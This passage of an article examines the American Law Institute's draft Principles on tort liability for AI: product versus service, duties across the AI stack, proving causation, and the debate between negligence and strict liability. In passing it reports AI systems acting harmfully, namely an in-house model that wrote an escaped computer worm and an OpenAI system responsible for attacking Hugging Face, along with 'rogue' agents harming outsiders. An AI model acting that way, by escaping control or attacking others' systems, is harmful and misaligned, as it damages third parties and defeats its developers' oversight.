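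Some objections to the copyright restatement do not apply to the AI project. Critics objected to restating a field that Congress governs by statute, but tort law comes mostly from judges. The senators also asked whether the copyright text should have been Principles, which is the form the AI text already takes. The complaints about procedure apply to both projects. Two professors control the wording of the AI text, and both have published their views on liability. Ramakrishnan has defended negligence, and Geistfeld has argued against the usual argument for strict liability. Many of the people who will vote on the text know little about how AI systems work.

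The companies also have influence because they know things the other reviewers do not. A judge can look up a claim about negligence law but cannot easily check a developer's claim that a certain safety test is impractical. According to the American Law Institute, Andy Song, the adviser from Google, gave members an overview of AI at the 2025 annual meeting. The members who will vote on the principles therefore learned some of what they know about the technology from a company that may have to pay damages under them, though this does not mean the talk was slanted.

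Companies can also oppose a text from outside the Institute. Levi, who was the Institute's president until May 2026, recalled that opponents of its Restatement on liability insurance had organized attacks on the Institute in several state legislatures. AI companies could do the same, or resign together as the copyright participants did. The reporters have reason to avoid both, which may lead them to make some compromises with the industry even if every adviser follows the rules. The Institute usually circulates emailed comments to all participants, so they can often see who asked for which change, but the public cannot.

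## What the drafts cover so far

The fullest public account of the drafts is Geistfeld's May 2026 interview with Consumer Finance Monitor. He and Ramakrishnan have shown newer material to the project's participants since then, so the current text may differ from his description.

### Scope

When it announced the project, the American Law Institute called bodily injury and property damage the "core problem". It left defamation, privacy and copyright to its Restatement projects on those subjects because each subject raises its own legal questions. The project therefore covers a claim by a forager who is poisoned after a chatbot says a mushroom is safe to eat, but not a defamation claim by a person for whom a chatbot invents a criminal record. The Institute promised to consider whether it needs a more comprehensive approach to harm from AI as the work goes on.

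The limit also leaves out some losses that the other projects don't obviously cover. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a bank account and sends the money abroad. The owner loses money but suffers no physical injury or property damage, and courts rarely allow negligence claims for purely financial loss. They are also wary of claims for emotional distress alone. In his article on foundation models, Ramakrishnan argues that courts should allow both kinds of claim when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would. The project will not take up that proposal unless the Institute widens its scope.

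The drafts deal first with companies that provide AI. Geistfeld is leaving for "round two" the cases in which the user is mainly responsible. These would probably include the case of a farmer who flies an AI-guided spraying drone in a high wind and poisons the neighbor's orchard.

### The plan of the text

The first principle applies tort law to AI models and systems, so the drafters have to define both terms. The duty of reasonable care comes next and covers anyone who "distributes, provides, or releases" a model or system. "Releases" probably matters most for developers who publish a model for anyone to download, because they may never sell it. Rules on proving causation follow. Geistfeld said this first part of the project is ultimately about commercial distribution, where he sees the main concern.

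That wording might not cover a model that its developer has kept in-house, such as the one that wrote the escaped computer worm in the example from van der Merwe and colleagues. Ordinary negligence law would still apply to that accident, but the Principles would give a judge less help unless another section deals with it.

### Product or service

A person injured by an AI system will normally sue for both negligence and products liability, and the court then has to decide whether the system is a product or a service. Geistfeld (2025) calls this the "predicate question" in his casebook, *Product Liability Law in the Age of AI*.

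For a long time, courts rarely had to decide what counted as a product, because the difference between a product such as a kettle and a service such as legal advice was plain. New York's highest court decided products cases for decades before it had to define "product". The reporters therefore had to work out why it mattered that a product could be touched. Geistfeld's answer is that a manufacturer's safety decisions are already built into an object when it goes on sale, so a court can examine a kettle's handle without knowing how anyone at the factory behaved. With a service, the court can examine only the provider's conduct, which is a matter for negligence.

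On this reasoning, an AI model resembles an ordinary product such as a kettle, because its developer settled much of its behavior before the user began using it. But a model produces information, and products law has never handled information well, because it is hard to say what the correct design of a piece of information would be. Geistfeld said that truth is sometimes the test, "but usually not".

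In the early social media cases, courts separated the content of information from the way a company delivers it, which Geistfeld compared to the cover of a book. They treated complaints about content as complaints about a service, but let complaints about delivery go forward under products liability. The judge in *Garcia* drew a similar line, and Bexis cites weak age checks as an example of a design feature the plaintiff could sue over.

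Geistfeld thinks this method fails for AI because every output is information. A driving system's command to brake is information, and so is a chatbot's advice about mushrooms. If all information counts as content, and all content as a service, then no output of an AI system could be a defective product, even if it worked like a machine part. The drafters need a rule about which kinds of information belong under products liability. They might separate commands that a machine carries out by itself from advice that a person reads and can reject. Geistfeld did not say in the interview which kinds the draft includes.

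Participants were lukewarm about this part of the draft at first. Geistfeld said their criticism helped him find an ambiguity in the wording, and that he felt "pretty comfortable" with the new version.

The classification may matter less than the effort spent on it suggests. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that products liability mixes strict and negligence-like rules, and that the mix varies by state. Geistfeld himself compares the architecture of a model to the frame of a car, where every design trades risk against benefit. A court deciding whether a design was reasonable will hear much the same evidence under either classification. The classification matters more when a system's failure doesn't result from anyone's design choice.

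### Duties that follow control

Ordinary goods, such as cars, pass along a chain from parts maker to assembler to dealer. AI companies instead build on one another's work, in what engineers call a stack. The foundation model is at the bottom and keeps running under the other layers. Other companies may train it further for a particular job, add filters, or connect it to tools and customers. The draft ties each company's duties to what it can control from its own layer.

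Geistfeld's example of a diagnostic model trained only on data from white men is a useful test of this if several companies share the work. Suppose a laboratory trains a foundation model, and the medical images in its training data come almost entirely from white men. A software company fine-tunes the model (trains it further on a smaller set of data) to find tumors in scans. The company then runs the tool as an online service for hospitals, and the tool misses a tumor in a Black woman.

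Geistfeld places the main duty to use representative data on the laboratory, because it chose the original data and the companies that build on its model cannot change that choice. In his simpler example, a company sets out to build a diagnostic tool and can easily foresee the danger to other patients. That example does not address the laboratory's possible argument that it made a general-purpose model and never expected hospitals to rely on it for reading scans.

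The software company did pick the medical use, so under Geistfeld's scheme it owes care in choosing the data for fine-tuning. Reasonable care would presumably also mean testing the tool on women and on patients of other races before selling it. Because the company runs the service, it can notice if the tool keeps missing tumors in certain patients, so it also has a duty to monitor. A laboratory that has handed over its model and sees none of the scans would not owe that duty, but it might if the hospitals sent their scans through its servers. The project may not address a hospital's liability for relying on the tool until the second round, although malpractice law already applies to the hospital's doctors.

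The scheme is fair to the companies because none of them pays for a decision it could not have changed, but it is harder on the patient, who has to find out which company's data caused the error while the companies blame each other.

Geistfeld said a company need only foresee the general kind of risk to be liable, not the exact accident, even when the system acts partly on its own. Somebody will ask a chatbot how to build a bioweapon, so reasonable care includes a filter. But van der Merwe and colleagues warn that courts may disagree about deliberate misuse. Many courts would probably hear such a suit, because AI companies acknowledge the danger. Others have shielded gun manufacturers from liability even for foreseeable misuse, and could do the same for AI companies.

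A court deciding what a careful company would have done needs to know what other companies do. Geistfeld thinks the disclosure laws in California and New York will help, because without them the public often learns about a company's safety measures only through litigation. Courts could then hold a careless company to practices its competitors have shown to be workable.

### Opaque models

Nobody can fully explain why a large model produced a particular output. Many scholars conclude from this that victims will rarely be able to prove negligence, and that the law should make companies pay for any harm their systems cause.

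Geistfeld considers the problem real but overstated. Many AI agents replace human workers in settings where people and machines must interact. He suggested, as a first approximation, that courts could expect such an agent to behave as a reasonable person would. If a delivery robot knocks over a pedestrian, the jury can compare its conduct with that of a careful courier without examining the software, just as juries already judge people without examining their thoughts.

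This works less well when no person does the same job, or when a company sells a system as safer than a person. Geistfeld expects to need "targeted rules of strict liability" for cases in which the model's inner workings do matter, but how many situations those rules would cover is still an open question.

### Proof by probabilities

The victim also has to prove that the company's failure caused the injury. By May the reporters had not yet worked on causation in depth, and Geistfeld expected it to be among their most contentious subjects. The closest comparison he could find was drug cases, where experts may know only that a medicine raises the risk of an illness.

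Take a drug after which 3 percent of patients develop cancer, and suppose that 1 percent would have developed it anyway. Of 10,000 people who took the drug, 300 fall ill, and the drug caused 200 of those cases. The chance that it caused any one patient's cancer is

(3% − 1%) / 3% = 67%.

Civil plaintiffs normally have to show that their version is more likely than not to be true, so on these figures all 300 could win, including the 100 whom the drug did not harm. If 2 percent would have fallen ill anyway, the chance that the drug caused a given plaintiff's cancer drops to 33 percent and all 300 lose, although the drug still gave 100 of them cancer.

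The same arithmetic applies to the diagnostic tool. Suppose it misses 100 tumors among women, and a tool trained on better data would have missed 60 of them. Bad data then caused 40 percent of the misses. No woman can show that bad data probably caused the miss in her case, so the company pays nothing for its carelessness.

Geistfeld called this a right without a remedy, which he said is a problem under several state constitutions. If nobody can ever prove causation, a company's duty of care has no practical effect. But he did not want to give plaintiffs "a free pass". One possible compromise comes from medical malpractice, where some states let a patient recover damages for a lost chance of survival, in proportion to the chance lost. Strict liability would not remove the difficulty, because the victim would still have to prove what caused the harm.

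### The reporters' own articles

Both reporters have also written about AI liability under their own names. The Institute has not approved any of this work, and it warns on its website for project commentary that such posts do not necessarily represent its position. The articles still show which arguments the reporters find persuasive.

Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues against strict enterprise liability, which would make AI companies pay for all the harm their products cause. Supporters assume that companies will buy insurance and spread the cost over their customers. Geistfeld objects that many victims are already insured. If a robot breaks a woman's leg, her health insurance covers the hospital bill. Under strict liability, the robot company's policy covers the same bill, and the company raises its prices to pay the premium, so the public pays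 twice for the same kind of protection. Strict liability may still make products safer, but people are worse off if they value the added safety at less than the cost of the extra insurance.

Whether that happens depends on the size of the two amounts. The argument is also weaker for victims whose own insurance pays little, and for bystanders, who may never buy the product and so don't benefit from a lower price.

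Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, expect fears about insuring AI liability to prove exaggerated or unwarranted. Many existing policies cover it without mentioning AI, and they think specialized policies will grow like cyber insurance, which is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. Their prediction doesn't refute Geistfeld, though, since liability insurance can be easy to buy and still duplicate coverage that victims already have. Sharkey is one of the project's advisers, and Abraham belongs to the consultative group. Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, finds enterprise liability better than negligence for some uses of AI. He would introduce it through a federal compensation scheme modeled on workers' compensation, which would replace state tort claims for the harms it covered.

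*Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* (Geistfeld, July 2026) turns to strict liability for malfunctions. It starts from the third Restatement, which treats a malfunction as a departure from what the manufacturer evidently intended. This definition works for an airbag, which the maker intends to inflate under certain physical conditions. If it does so and the passenger is hurt anyway, it has not malfunctioned. But a developer typically writes an AI safety measure as a goal, such as "do not crash". Every crash then departs from the developer's intention and triggers strict liability, even if no one could have built the system better. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax", because a company takes on liability by trying to prevent harm.

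He proposes returning to section 402A of the second Restatement, which he reads as a promise about how a product will perform. A court would decide whether the system was more dangerous than consumers expected. Consumers who have received an adequate warning do not expect perfection, so a crash alone would not prove a malfunction. The proposal removes the tax, but it gives companies a reason to lower expectations with warnings, which a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car will not have read.

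Ramakrishnan's article, published in 2026, is a qualified defense of negligence as the main basis for holding foundation-model developers liable. One reason he gives is that negligence covers cases that products liability fits poorly, such as when a developer stores a model carelessly, gives it away or uses it only internally. He also stresses that society gets benefits from a model that its developer is never paid for. Suppose a model brings its maker $20 million and the rest of the public $100 million, and causes $30 million of harm that no reasonable precaution could prevent. Under strict liability, the maker would lose $10 million by releasing the model and might not do so, although the public would be far better off with it. Under negligence, a careful maker would not have to pay for the harm, so it would profit from releasing the model.

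He would still change the law in the victim's favor. If a model did something closely resembling a crime or an intentional wrong, or plainly failed to perform as safely as people could legitimately expect, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. Products liability has a similar rule for malfunctions. The change would deal with much of the opacity problem, but the jury could still decide that the developer had been careful.

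### The argument for stricter liability

Gabriel Weil, who had proposed punitive damages to deter catastrophes, thinks negligence liability is not enough. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, published on October 30, Weil (2026) called for three changes to hold AI companies responsible for what their systems do and for catastrophic risks.

Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* argues for strict liability by comparing the development of frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, activities that are uncommon and remain very risky even when done carefully. It is easy to show that developing frontier AI is uncommon, because few companies can afford the computing power to train a frontier model. It is harder to show that a serious danger remains after a developer has taken reasonable care.

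Events in 2026 strengthened this argument. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) cites the hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI took nearly a week to realize it was responsible, and then disclosed breaches at several other services. Porcaro concludes that nobody can fully remove the risk advanced AI poses to digital infrastructure. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, written for lawyers in October, Hawthorne raises the same doubt about whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care cannot prevent an agent from harming outsiders.

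The hack is weaker evidence for strict liability than it looks, because the victims might win under existing law. If a company fails to notice for days that its own system is attacking another business, a jury could well find that it monitored the system carelessly. A better example for Weil would be an agent that did serious damage even though its developer had tested it thoroughly, watched it closely and shut it down at once.

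The reporters' published work answers Weil in several ways. Ramakrishnan, writing with van der Merwe and Anderljung, noted that courts seldom add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities and that they weigh an activity's value to society as well as its danger. Courts also usually refuse to apply the rule to manufacturers once a dangerous object has left their hands, which would protect a developer whose customers run the model themselves. These are strong points for a project that promises to apply existing law, but they matter less to a legislature, which can change the law if it finds Weil's policy arguments convincing.

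The two sides disagree most about disasters too costly for any company to pay for. In a reply to Ramakrishnan and his coauthors for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil agreed that existing tort law falls short here but denied that this is inevitable. He proposes punitive damages to fill the gap, whereas Ramakrishnan relies on regulation. In his 2026 article he adds that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing the dangers of their own models, and he wants government bodies or neutral experts to make sure they do. The Institute can recommend such oversight to legislatures, but courts cannot create it by following the Institute's Principles.
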